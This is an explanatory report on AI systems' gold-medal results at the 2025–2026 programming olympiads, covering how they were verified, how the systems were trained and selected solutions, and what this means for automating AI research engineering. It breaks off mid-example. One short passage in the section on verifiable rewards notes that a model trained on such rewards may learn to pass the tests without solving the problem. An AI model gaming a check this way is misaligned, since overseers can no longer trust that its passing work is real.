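# The 2025 programming-contest gold medals of AI systems, and what they say about automating machine-learning engineering

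## What do programming contests test, and what do research engineers do?

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated algorithmic problems within a time limit. Software called the judge runs each program on hidden tests and returns a verdict or a score. The two best-known contests for students are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where secondary-school students compete individually, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where universities compete in teams of three. In August and September 2025, the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal results for their systems at these contests.

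*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports only contest results, none of which measures engineering work. Lin and Cheng, who led Google DeepMind's entry, write that the skills the ICPC demands "are the same skills needed in many scientific and engineering fields", and give the design of drugs and microchips as examples. That may be true, and it comes close to arguing that, because AI now programs as well as the best students, it may soon do the engineering behind AI research. Such automation could speed up AI progress itself.

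Forecasters care whether AI systems that win programming contests can also do engineering, because automated engineering could speed up its own improvement. AI companies improve their models by running experiments, and every experiment needs people to write the code, keep the machines running and find out why a result looks wrong. Such people are scarce and expensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, advertises a London post called *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* at £260,000 to £630,000 a year. If software could do the job, a company could have as many engineers as its computers could run. Their experiments would yield better models, which would in turn be better engineers. Experiments also need chips and weeks of computing time, so adding engineers would speed up progress only so far. Even so, whether a forecaster expects this loop to start soon greatly affects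 what they predict for the next few years.

### The IOI: partial credit and many attempts

Each country sends up to four students to the IOI, where they compete individually over two days. The 2025 contest took place in Sucre, Bolivia. Under the contest rules (IOI, 2025), contestants get three tasks and five hours each day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600.

Each task is divided into subtasks worth separate points. Typically, an early subtask allows only small inputs, so a slow method is enough, and the last one requires the full solution. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of the test cases, so a single failure can lose the whole subtask. The contestant's score for the task is the sum of their best scores on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the rules, one program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks, and another scores 0 and 40.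 The contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70, although neither program earned more than 40 by itself.

A contestant may submit up to 50 programs for each task, at most one a minute except in the last 15 minutes. After each submission, the judge reports the score on every subtask. If the program falls short on a subtask, the judge also gives the number of one failed test case and the reason it failed, such as a wrong output or a timeout, but not the test's contents. The limit of 50 hardly affects human contestants, but it matters more for an AI system, which can write thousands of programs and then has to choose which to submit.

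The score needed for a gold medal at the IOI changes each year with the tasks and the contestants. IOI's *Regulations* (2024) set the gold threshold at the largest score that still gives gold to at least one twelfth of all contestants. They set the other thresholds the same way, so that at least a quarter of contestants receive gold or silver and at least half receive a medal. A host country may also enter a second, unranked team, whose members receive whatever medal their scores would have earned. A "gold-medal score" by an AI system is based on the same kind of comparison with the human threshold.

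### The ICPC World Finals: all or nothing, and the clock

At the ICPC, each team of three students shares one computer for five hours. The September 2025 finals in Baku had 12 problems and 139 teams. A program that fails even one hidden test earns no credit, and the team that solves the most problems wins.

Ties are common, and among the top twelve places total time breaks them. For each problem that a team solves, the judges count the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted run, and add 20 minutes for every earlier rejected run on that problem:

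total time = sum over solved problems of (minute of acceptance + 20 × rejected runs)

Runs that fail to compile carry no penalty, and problems that a team never solves add nothing.

Two teams near the bottom of the final scoreboard of ICPC (2025) illustrate the scoring. NU-FAST Karachi solved three problems, at minutes 34, 101 and 128, with one rejected run on each of the last two, for a total of 34 + 101 + 128 + 2 × 20 = 303. The University of Balamand solved the same three at minutes 38, 111 and 153, with two rejected runs on one of them, for a total of 38 + 111 + 153 + 2 × 20 = 342. Balamand also had three rejected runs on a fourth problem, but these added nothing to its total because it never solved that problem.

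Teams look for the easy problems first because the clock for every problem starts when the contest does. A solution that takes ten minutes to write still adds 200 minutes to the team's total if it is submitted at minute 200. Careless submissions can also lose a team a medal. Tsinghua University took the last gold with nine problems and 865 minutes, and Peking University, also with nine, took silver with 887. Tsinghua would have finished behind Peking if it had made two more rejected submissions on problems it later solved.

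Even at this level, human teams submit many incorrect solutions. The judge accepted 887 of the 1,877 runs they submitted over the five hours. The problems also varied widely in difficulty. 138 teams solved problem D, two solved problem G, and none solved problem C.

Gold goes to the top four teams, about 3 percent of the 2025 field, so "gold" at the ICPC is a scarcer thing than at the IOI, where roughly 8 percent of contestants get it. (For the 2026 finals, due in Dubai in November, ICPC has extended silver to tenth place and bronze to twentieth, but gold still goes to four teams.)

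### One problem, from statement to verdict

Problem D, "Buggy Rover", is short enough to go through in full. *Buggy Rover* (2026), an entry in a personal archive of contest problems, reproduces the official text and adds a solution.

A rover moves over a grid of flat and rocky cells. Its software ranks the four compass directions, and at each move the rover takes the highest-ranked direction that does not lead onto a rock or off the grid. A cosmic ray may change the ranking between moves. Given a map and a log of the rover's moves, the program must print the smallest number of times the ranking could have changed.

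The grid has at most 200 rows and 200 columns, and the log has at most 10,000 moves. ICPC (2025) allows the program two seconds for each test run and at most 2 gigabytes of memory.

The statement ends with three sample inputs and their answers. In the first, the rover starts in the middle of the bottom row and goes north, north, east, north. Before its second move all four neighbouring cells are open, so north must come first in the ordering. Before the third move all four are open again, but the rover goes east, so the ordering must change to put east first. The fourth move needs no further change, because the rover has reached the eastern edge and an ordering of east and then north sends it north. Only one change is needed, so the answer is 1.

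A contestant has to turn this kind of reasoning into a method that is fast enough for the largest input. Trying every possible history is hopeless, because four directions have 24 orderings and 10,000 moves would allow 24 to the power of 10,000 histories. The archive's solution first works out, for each move, which of the 24 orderings could have produced it. It then goes through the log once, and for every ordering p that fits move i it stores the fewest changes that can explain the log so far and end in p:

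dp[i][p] = minimum over q of ( dp[i−1][q] + [p ≠ q] )

Here q runs over the orderings that fit the previous move, and the last bracket is 1 if the ordering changes and 0 otherwise. The answer is the smallest value after the final move. This takes at most 24 × 24 × 10,000 steps, or under six million, which a computer can do in well under two seconds. This technique is called dynamic programming, and most of the difficulty in the problem is recognising that it applies.

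The team submits its program, and the judge runs it on tests the team has not seen. The reply is "accepted" or one of four rejections: compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded, or wrong answer. A program that gets the samples right but mishandles, say, a grid one cell wide would get "wrong answer" with no hint about why.

Programming contests mostly test the ability to find a method, to be sure that it is correct and fast enough, and to code it quickly without a mistake. The problem statement contains everything the contestant needs. Contestants can also rely on a solution existing, because ICPC's judges have solved every problem beforehand in at least two different groups of programming languages.

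### The vocabulary of AI contestants

An AI system that attempts "Buggy Rover" has a language model at its core, probably a **reasoning model**, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The model might list the 24 orderings, try a recurrence, check it by hand on the first sample and then write the program. The computation a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training, is called **test-time compute**. Developers can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts in parallel.

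A **harness** is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code and chooses among its attempts. A model that uses a harness to take many actions in a row, such as editing files and running commands, is an **agent**. Google DeepMind's ICPC entry used several agents. According to Lin and Cheng, each agent proposed a solution and ran code and tests in a terminal, and the system then refined the solutions based on all the attempts. A contest score therefore belongs to a model together with its harness and its budget of test-time compute, and the same model might do much worse with a simpler harness or less compute.

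Contests also matter for how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. A **verifiable reward** is one that a program can compute, such as whether some code passes its tests. A contest judge computes this reward, and anyone can rebuild the IOI's judge because IOI (2025) publishes the tasks with their test data.

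However, a program can pass the tests without solving the problem. The IOI forbids contestants from using the judge's feedback to work out what the hidden tests contain and then fitting a program to them. Under its rules, such a program can be recognised because it would solve significantly fewer cases on an equivalent set of tests made with a different random seed. A model trained on a verifiable reward may likewise learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

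### Research engineering

**Research engineering** is the work of building, running, debugging and speeding up the code and experiments used to develop machine-learning systems. Job advertisements are a reasonable guide to what it involves. The ones below all come from Anthropic, and they describe what one company wants from its staff but don't show how the staff spend their time.

Some of the work is on data. Anthropic wants an engineer to build and maintain a large web crawler and run experiments on the quality of what it collects. A series of programs called a data pipeline then extracts text from the web pages, filters it and puts it into the form that training requires.

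Research engineers also work on training runs. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text on many chips at once. Anthropic says its pretraining team's duties include performance optimization (getting the same computation done in less time or on fewer chips), hardware debugging, experimental design and coordinating launches, when problems come up "that can't wait for tomorrow".

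Debugging is part of all this work. The London post mentioned above requires resolving faults in hardware, networking, training dynamics (how the model's behaviour changes as training goes on) and the systems that evaluate the model. If a model's error rate jumps on the ninth day of a run, a chip may be failing, a batch of text may be corrupt, the training settings may be too aggressive, or the model may be fine and the code that measures the error may have a bug. The engineer has to find out which, without the written problem statement that a contestant can reread.

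Writing that measuring code is a large job. Evaluation code gives a model tasks and scores its answers, and a research team that can't trust it can't tell whether a change helped. A related job at Anthropic, on the rewards used in training, calls for monitoring to catch faulty reward signals during a run. Anthropic also wants whoever holds that job to turn "ambiguous requirements into well-scoped engineering projects", which a contest's problem-setters do before the contestants arrive.

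None of these duties includes deciding what is worth finding out. Another Anthropic post mentions "translating research ideas into reliable engineering systems", which separates the idea from the system. In practice the line is blurry, and Anthropic describes its pretraining role as sitting at the boundary of research and engineering. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a model would learn more if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages. Forming that suspicion, and judging it more promising than fifty others, is choosing a research question. Research engineering is writing the program that finds near-duplicates, training one small model with them and one without, noticing that the second run used the wrong settings, and repeating it. It also includes much of the experiment's design, such as working out how small the models can be before the comparison stops being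 informative.

An AI system could take over the second kind of work and leave the first to people. Some developers want to automate both. Anthropic, for example, has a team trying to build an "AI scientist", though that team is still advertising for research engineers to build its infrastructure.

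## What did AI systems achieve at the two contests, and who checked it?

OpenAI reported gold-medal scores at both contests in 2025, and Google DeepMind reported one at the ICPC. Two more results followed in the summer of 2026, from OpenAI at the finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest company, and from the chipmaker NVIDIA on the 2026 IOI tasks.

| Contest | Entrant | Reported result | Against the human field |
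|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | Just short of a bronze medal |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 of 600 points | Behind 5 of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | Would have placed second |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm division | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | First |
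| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points | Best contestant scored 498.27 |

The evidence behind these rows varies a good deal. A judge can establish that a program is correct, but not who wrote it. Someone independent has to watch the system run to confirm that no engineer gave it a hint, picked the best of its attempts or restarted it when it got stuck.

### OpenAI's score at the IOI

The reported score of 533.29 is about 95 points above the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3, which is nearly the value of one task. At least 28 of the 330 contestants won gold under the one-twelfth rule, and OpenAI's system would have placed well inside that group.

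The claim to sixth place comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu announced the system had beaten every other AI entrant and all but five of the humans.

A year earlier, OpenAI's system had finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a medal. OpenAI had heavily fine-tuned a model for that contest and built an elaborate harness around it by hand. OpenAI says that in 2025 it trained no model specially for the IOI and put a much simpler harness around several general-purpose models. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the strongest was the model that had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and that the team had used it unmodified.

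Moving from the middle of the field to the 98th percentile in a year is a large jump, and it is more impressive if the preparation became less specialised. The company calls the models "general-purpose", but their ordinary training could still have included any number of contest problems.

### What the IOI could vouch for

The invitation to AI companies came out of talks about sponsorship. According to the minutes of the IOI's International Committee, published by IOI (2025), the president, Sun Teck Tan, had discussed it with the treasurer and with Luca Versari of the technical committee, but not with the full International Committee. When the members met in Sucre, Tan told them that one company would compete on site and two remotely, with the remote ones starting an hour after the contestants each day. He said that nobody had signed any agreements and that only the on-site company had a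 protocol to follow.

On the eve of the first contest day, Tan told the General Assembly of national delegations that four companies were competing off site and one on site, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). This was more than the earlier count, perhaps because two companies had joined since. Versari told the same meeting that the organisers had approached more than six companies.

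The International Committee had by then decided what each kind of entrant could claim. Staff at the contest site would check on-site entrants, for example to make sure that they had no internet access, while online entry was "verified only by the honour system". An on-site company could therefore announce that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction. An online company could say that it had kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions, but it had to add that nobody had verified or supervised its entry for human interaction.

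OpenAI entered online, so no independent observer could see how it produced its programs. The IOI's technical committee had built an interface for AI systems to submit programs to the contest software, which presumably graded OpenAI's programs as it graded everyone else's. The Decoder's report of the announcement mentions the online track, the five hours and the cap of 50 submissions but leaves out the caveat about human interaction, so its readers could easily have thought the result was supervised.

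The scientific committee, which oversees the tasks, worried about leaks as well as human help. Delegation leaders receive the tasks the evening before each contest day to translate them, so dozens of people know the problems overnight. The leaders go into quarantine for this reason, but the quarantine doesn't cover a company working from its own offices.

There is no sign that OpenAI's staff exploited any of this. Only an exceptional programmer could have added much to a score that just five of the world's best young programmers beat, but OpenAI employs such people. Borys Minaiev, who works on its reasoning models, is an ICPC world champion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. A better reason to believe the score is that OpenAI's systems did even better against the human field in two later contests.

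OpenAI also sponsored the IOI. In his report to the assembly, Tan thanked it as one of three new sponsors. The treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers, told the International Committee that AI companies were paying for the competition and that the sums were "substantial", but the amounts were part of private agreements. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked the assembly's officers for a figure but didn't get one.

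The IOI needs this money. Schrijvers later put central sponsorship at roughly €300,000, according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), and Tan had told the committee in Sucre that the 2025 contest might not have happened without global sponsors. The payments cast little doubt on the score, since software runs the tests. They matter more for the publicity, because the IOI had to approve OpenAI's announcement, and object if it overstated the supervision, while taking OpenAI's money.

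### Complaints, an embargo and a stricter rule

Many delegates disliked how the AI competition had come about. Tan apologised to the assembly for the lack of communication, and the IOI's assembly minutes record several speakers' anger about transparency. Australia's delegation worried about claims some companies had made on social media after other competitions. Ben Burton, a former president, had already told the International Committee about the backlash at the IMO, where people felt AI companies had drawn attention away from the students. He also wanted every volunteer told about the AI entries, so that anyone with a personal objection could step aside.

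Before the assembly debated the matter, the committee had agreed on an embargo to keep attention on the contestants. Companies could not publish anything until a week after the closing ceremony, had to clear their wording with the IOI, and could not mention other AI companies. Hsu's claim that OpenAI's system had beaten all other AI entrants seems at odds with the last condition, although it named no rival.

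In a straw poll on the eve of the contest, a solid majority of delegations were "mostly okay" with going ahead, as long as this did not imply support for future AI competitions. They were much keener after a long discussion later in the week, when 32 delegations favoured holding such competitions and 1 was opposed. They pushed hard to allow only on-site entry.

The scientific committee agreed, and recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results in future. Companies would bring their own hardware, and the IOI would monitor the run and enforce the limits. This would also limit test-time compute in practice, because a system could use only the machines that its company can ship to the contest and plug in there. OpenAI's sixth place would not have counted as official under this rule.

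### Twelve out of twelve in Baku

At the ICPC finals on 4 September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. It solved 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The eight rejected submissions did not affect its rank, because the best human team solved only 11 problems.

VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) credited the perfect score to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. But in the announcement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad wrote that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both produced solutions, and that the experimental model chose which ones to submit. According to the announcement, GPT-5 solved 11 problems and the experimental model solved the remaining one.

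So even the 11 are not quite a result for GPT-5 alone, because a second and perhaps stronger model picked among the candidates. Outsiders can't rerun the combination, because OpenAI did not plan to release the experimental model (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*).

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved 10 of the 12 problems. Within half an hour it had solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that a group of reservoirs fills as fast as possible. Lin and Cheng note that the best human and AI solutions together covered all 12 problems, so university teams must have solved the two that Gemini missed.

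The claim that Gemini would have come second, with 10 problems solved in a combined time of 677 minutes, is consistent with ICPC's scoreboard. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems in 1,478 minutes, and the University of Tokyo followed with 10 in 1,116.

It's unclear whether the 677 minutes include penalties for rejected submissions or account for Gemini starting 10 minutes after the students. A commenter on a post by jonathanirvings at Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, counted 17 submissions for Gemini's 10 problems. Seven rejected submissions would add 140 penalty minutes if they were all on problems that Gemini went on to solve. The late start could add another 10 minutes per problem. Even if Google left out both, the total would be 677 + 140 + 100 = 917 minutes, still well ahead of Tokyo.

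Gemini started far faster than the students, solving eight problems in its first 45 minutes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology team, which finished in eighth place, had solved three by minute 45 and solved its eighth problem at minute 204. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because each team of three shares one computer, while Google's system ran several agents at once.

Lin and Cheng add that a similar version of Gemini reaches gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals. This claim deserves less weight because Google ran those tests internally. The problems were also already public, unlike the Baku problems, which were new to everyone, so the model's training data may have included solutions to them.

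One Codeforces commenter thought the ICPC was the first major programming contest in which an AI system had beaten every human contestant. The commenter suspected that the style of ICPC problems suits AI, which would explain why OpenAI's system finished behind five high-school contestants at the IOI a few weeks before it outscored the world's best university teams.

### Two test environments

OpenAI and Google competed under different conditions from each other and from the students.

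OpenAI says it officially entered an on-site AI track. It received the problems in the same PDF as the student teams, had the same five hours, and submitted to the same judge at the same time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the company described these conditions as the same ones the students had.

The official wording seems to have been more careful. Commenters under jonathanirvings's post quote a statement that OpenAI worked through a special AI test environment added to the judge, and "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". So OpenAI's system had the same problems, time limit and judge as the students, but not the same computing environment. Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher, later confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs in a sandbox (a sealed-off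 place to run code) without internet access, according to an update to Willison's post.

Google's system competed remotely, in what Lin and Cheng call a live online environment that followed ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers. One commenter took this to be nearly the same as the students' contest, and suspected OpenAI of choosing looser conditions to outshine Google. The quoted wording doesn't support a claim that strong, because it compares OpenAI's environment with the students' and doesn't mention Google's.

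ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were complete and accepted. Lin and Cheng write in their post that the review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". VentureBeat reported that both entries had been supervised, a stronger claim than Google made about its own entry. Commenters discussing OpenAI's entry quote the phrase "under ICPC oversight", but when one of them asked what the oversight had consisted of, nobody in the discussion knew.

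There is better evidence for the ICPC results than for OpenAI's IOI score, although it falls short of what the IOI now wants. The ICPC organisers knew of both entries and worked with both companies, and ICPC confirmed Google's solutions. OpenAI says the official judge tested its programs alongside the students'. Both companies published their programs, so anyone can read them and run them on new inputs. None of this rules out human help during the five-hour contest. The IOI's on-site rules were meant to rule it out, and ICPC's quoted wording gives no comparable assurance.

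OpenAI may have sponsored this contest too. A commenter in *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*, a forum thread started by pykello, lists it with Huawei as one of the event's two "Diamond" sponsors, and quotes a welcome note to the finalists by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki predicted in the note that AI would eventually solve even the hardest contest problems yet seen. A forum comment is weak evidence of the sponsorship, though the quotation suggests that the commenter had a copy of the programme.

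### What the companies kept to themselves

Neither company disclosed how much computation its system used or what the run cost, which is the biggest gap in the record. A five-hour limit restricts a company far less than it restricts three students with one computer, because the company can run another thousand copies of its model. Two systems might also earn the same score although one needed a single server and the other a large part of a data centre. That difference matters as much as the score when judging whether such systems could replace paid engineers.

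The submission counts don't help much in working out how many programs each system wrote. A system that solves a problem on its first submission may have written one program, or thousands and discarded the rest. A commenter on jonathanirvings's post asked about this, and also whether the systems had tested their programs before submitting. El-Kishky, and separately Lin and Cheng, have since answered the second question by saying that the systems could run code, but the number of discarded programs is still unknown.

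Another commenter found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had solved Problem C, which no team solved, before the much easier Problem L. Someone replied that this order would make sense if OpenAI had run a separate copy of the system on each problem, and that the closely spaced submission times were consistent with that. This is a reasonable guess, and a log of the run would confirm it or rule it out.

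The public also couldn't use the systems that won. Google offered paying subscribers a lightweight version of Deep Think, and OpenAI's customers had GPT-5 without the experimental model that chose which solutions to submit. A commenter who tried the public GPT-5 on a recent Codeforces problem complained that it was still failing after 40 minutes. That is one person's experience with one problem, but it is a reason not to assume that the products on sale in September 2025 could match the medal-winning results.

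### The contests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI entered a system in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where some of the world's strongest competitive programmers compete on problems of the same general kind as the ICPC's. According to The Decoder, the system solved all five problems and finished first by a wide margin.

OpenAI's system solved the first three problems with little trouble but needed about three hours to solve the fourth. Minaiev, who commented on the livestream, had expected it to solve everything. In OpenAI's tests on earlier AtCoder contests, it had usually finished within an hour. Minaiev said the last two problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and called the result rather unexpected.

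The competitive programmer Psyho also concluded from the slow fourth problem that AI systems are past the stage where they either find a solution quickly or are completely helpless. OpenAI's ninth submission in Baku may have been an early example of this change. If he is right, failure in the first hour is no longer a good sign that a system will fail in the end.

NVIDIA's reported score of 535.4 on the IOI 2026 tasks is almost the same as OpenAI's score in 2025. But five contestants beat OpenAI's system in 2025, while the best contestant in 2026 scored 498.27, about 37 points less than NVIDIA. Because the tasks change every year, a system's rank against the human contestants is a better guide to its performance than its points.

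NVIDIA's run may not have been an official entry. When the International Committee met in February 2026, Tan said he intended to hold an AI contest at that year's IOI, more formally than in 2025. The secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not agreed to one, according to the IOI's minutes. The members were cautious but open to the idea, and set up a working group. One member, Fredrik Niemelä, stressed that the group would need a clear plan by June.

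The contest was planned for August, so these minutes can't show whether the plan went ahead or whether NVIDIA took part under it. Without confirmation from the IOI, 535.4 is best treated as a score on the contest's tasks, not a place in the contest. It also matters whether NVIDIA ran its system during the contest or afterwards, when the tasks and solutions were becoming public.

The ICPC offers no comparison for 2026 until its finals in November.

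## How do the systems solve contest problems?

All the contest systems whose methods are public work in much the same way. Developers train a language model on thousands of old contest problems and reward it when its programs pass the tests. During a contest, the model reasons at length about each problem and writes many candidate programs. The judge's tests are hidden, so the system generates its own test inputs and runs the candidates on them. It then picks a few programs to submit, and some systems use the judge's verdicts to write better programs.

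OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published only a few sentences on how their 2025 entries solved the contest problems. Most of the detail below comes from a paper on OpenAI's earlier systems and from two papers by NVIDIA, which disclosed the number of attempts, the prompts and some of the costs.

### Training on judged problems

Old contest problems make good training material because they come with tests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites. The company kept a problem only if known correct solutions passed its tests and known wrong ones failed.

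Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million solutions with their reasoning, and NVIDIA trained a smaller model to reproduce them. In some examples, the stronger model improved an earlier attempt, so the smaller model also learned to revise.

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward came next. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. A program received a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, and the training procedure compared each program with the other 15 for the same problem.

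Suppose 4 of the 16 pass. A passing program earns 1 while the other 15 average 3/15 = 0.2, so it is 0.8 better than the rest, and training makes the reasoning behind it more likely. A failing program is 4/15, or about 0.27, worse than the rest, and training makes its reasoning less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so the useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

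On the IOI 2025 tasks, with one attempt per problem, the smaller model averaged 130 points before any of this training, 280 after imitation, and 291 after reinforcement learning. Imitation worked so well because there was a stronger model to copy. A company training the strongest model in the world doesn't have that option, so the small gain from reinforcement learning here does not show that it is unimportant.

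OpenAI gives reinforcement learning much more of the credit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, traces the rise in the company's models' ratings on Codeforces. These work like chess ratings, so a contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead in about 10 of 11 contests.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
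| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early reasoning model | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: o1 with more reinforcement learning on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI estimated these ratings by simulating past contests. For o3, it assumed the model took as long on each problem as a typical human who solved it. The model was faster than that, so the assumption if anything lowered its rating.

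### Hand-built selection: o1-ioi

o1-ioi was the OpenAI system that narrowly missed a medal at the 2024 IOI. Its harness split each task into its subtasks and gave the model a separate problem statement for each one, with everything about the others removed. The model then wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 for each problem.)

Next, the model wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and other programs, called validators, to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The harness collected 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted. It had no answer key for these inputs, so it ran every candidate program on all 256 and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. Two programs that agree on 256 inputs are probably both right or both wrong, so submitting one of them tests the whole cluster.

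The harness scored every program to decide which cluster to try first. A program lost points for failing the public tests or for errors on the generated inputs, and a separately trained scoring function estimated its quality. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from that cluster. OpenAI tuned the weights on earlier years' IOI tasks. The harness then submitted up to 50 programs per task, taking the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest. After solving an easy subtask, it could also discard any program for a harder version whose answers on the easy inputs differed from the accepted program's.

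This procedure earned 213 points, while 50 random picks per problem would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and skipped selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the harness had not selected them.

### Why many attempts pay

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and tries 200 times independently. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one success is

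1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 200 programs will be correct, but the system still has to pick one of them out. If it submits one program at random, its chance of success is 2%. Ten random submissions give 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and fifty, the IOI's limit, give about 64%. Better selection could raise this to nearly 98%, which is why the developers put so much work into clustering and testing.

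In OpenAI's tests of o3 on Codeforces problems, the model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem. For one hard problem only 12 were correct, so ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 10% of the time. A learned scoring function ranked the programs, and the first one submitted was correct. On another problem, also with 12 correct programs, the system needed nine submissions. On a third, seven programs were correct, but the system did not find any of them in ten tries.

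The calculation only works if the model has a 2% chance of solving the specific problem it is attempting. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others would also average 2%, but 200 attempts would be no better than one. For 23 of the 102 Codeforces problems, none of o3's 1,162 programs was correct.

The quality of the self-made tests also matters, because random inputs rarely trigger the bugs that separate a correct program from a nearly correct one. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes a system that analyzes how the candidate programs behave and then designs inputs likely to expose errors. Across five sets of contest problems, the system improved results by up to 10 to 15% over existing ways of choosing a program.

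### o3 and the end of the hand-built harness

OpenAI later ran a version of o3 on the same six IOI 2024 tasks. The model received each task whole rather than split into subtasks. For each task, it wrote 1,024 programs, and the harness submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, which kept within the limit of 50 submissions. The score was 395.64, well above the gold threshold. The test was retrospective, but the contest took place after the model's training-data cut-off, and OpenAI searched the training data for the tasks and did not find them.

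OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to do much of the checking itself while reasoning. When a solution is hard to verify, it often writes a second program that is slow but obviously correct, and compares their outputs on small inputs. In "Buggy Rover", for example, a contestant could write a program that tries every possible history of the rover's software. This would take far too long for 10,000 moves, but for two moves there are only 24 × 24 = 576 histories. If the slow program and the fast one disagree on any small map, at least one has a bug. o3 learned this strategy through reinforcement learning, without being programmed to use it, presumably because programs checked this way passed the tests more often.

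o3 still needed some selection. It wrote over a thousand programs per task, and a rule picked 50 of them. But OpenAI could drop the clustering, the separate test generators and the tuned formula.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed about 2025

At the ICPC, OpenAI seems to have gone further in the same direction by letting its experimental reasoning model, rather than a formula, choose which solutions to submit. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Mostafa Rohaninejad wrote that the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC.

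The first submission was correct on eleven of the twelve problems. The experimental model may have been very good at choosing which candidates to submit, or most of the candidates may have been correct, which would have made choosing easy. OpenAI has not published the share of candidates that were correct, which would show which explanation is right. It also has not explained whether the ninth submission on the hardest problem, which succeeded, was a revision of the earlier eight or a new idea.

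Lin and Cheng describe Gemini's several agents and write that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason and write code for some of the hardest problems programmers have faced, and to learn from feedback on the results. They also credit advances in pretraining and "parallel thinking", but don't explain the training methods or say how many agents there were.

### Gemini's solution to Problem C

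Lin and Cheng do describe how Gemini solved Problem C, the one about filling reservoirs that defeated every university team.

Liquid flows through a network of ducts into a set of reservoirs, and each duct may be open, closed or partly open. The aim is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. If they are all the same size, that means making the slowest inflow as fast as possible. The ducts have infinitely many possible settings, and liquid sent to one reservoir cannot go to another.

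Gemini's solution starts with an easier problem, in which each reservoir has a priority, the priorities add up to 1, and each litre is worth the priority of the reservoir it reaches. The program finds the setting that delivers the most value by working backwards from the reservoirs. At each junction, it has already calculated what a litre is worth at the end of every outgoing duct, so it sends everything down the best one. This technique, called dynamic programming, also solves "Buggy Rover".

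The value found this way is a weighted average of the inflows, so it can't be lower than the best possible slowest inflow. The two are equal for the right priorities, by the minimax theorem, a classic result of game theory. The program therefore searches for the priorities that minimize the greatest deliverable value.

A toy network, much simpler than the contest's, shows how this works. One litre a minute arrives at a junction with two ducts. The first leads to reservoir A. The second leads to reservoir B but leaks three quarters of whatever enters it. If A has priority p and B has 1 − p, a litre is worth p in the first duct and (1 − p)/4 in the second, and the greatest value is the larger of these:

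value(p) = max( p, (1 − p)/4 )

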